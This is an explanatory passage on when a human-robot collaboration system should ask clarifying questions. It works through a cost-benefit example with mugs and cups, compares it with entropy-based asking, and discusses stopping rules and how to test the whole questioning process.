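A robot can weigh the benefit of each question against a penalty for asking it. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks only if its entropy over the user's possible goals exceeds a penalty for interrupting. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, but they keep it constant in their experiments and leave open when the model should stop.

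A robot that uses entropy alone to decide whether to ask can ask too many questions. In the example of the two mugs and two cups, suppose the robot asks only yes-or-no questions, and bringing the wrong object is as much trouble for the user as answering three of them. Asking "the ceramic one?" raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. On average, this saves the user as much trouble as answering 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 questions, so the robot should ask. If the answer is "no", the glass mug is right with a probability of 67%. Asking "the glass one?" would raise this to 83%, which saves only as much trouble as answering half a question. Continuing to ask until one object is left would also be more trouble than it saves, so the robot should bring the glass mug. But the second question would still have an information gain of 0.92 bits, almost as high as that of the first.

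If a mistake could start a fire, the same calculation would lead the robot to ask many more questions, though checking the bowl would be better still. The robot also needs a sound estimate of its own confidence. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a method that asked only when the model's confidence was low never asked a needless question, but it also failed to ask in 39% of the ambiguous cases.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) argues for testing the whole process, including how a system uses the reply and when it stops asking, because most benchmarks judge only single questions. For a kitchen robot, the test should include users who give vague answers or lose patience. The robot should stop asking when the remaining options are equally acceptable, or when a clear answer shows that the user can't supply the missing information. In other cases, it should stop at a fixed limit, such as the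 four questions in ProCompNav's main tests. At the limit, it can guess which mug the user meant, but it should leave the microwave off if it still doesn't know whether the bowl is safe to heat.
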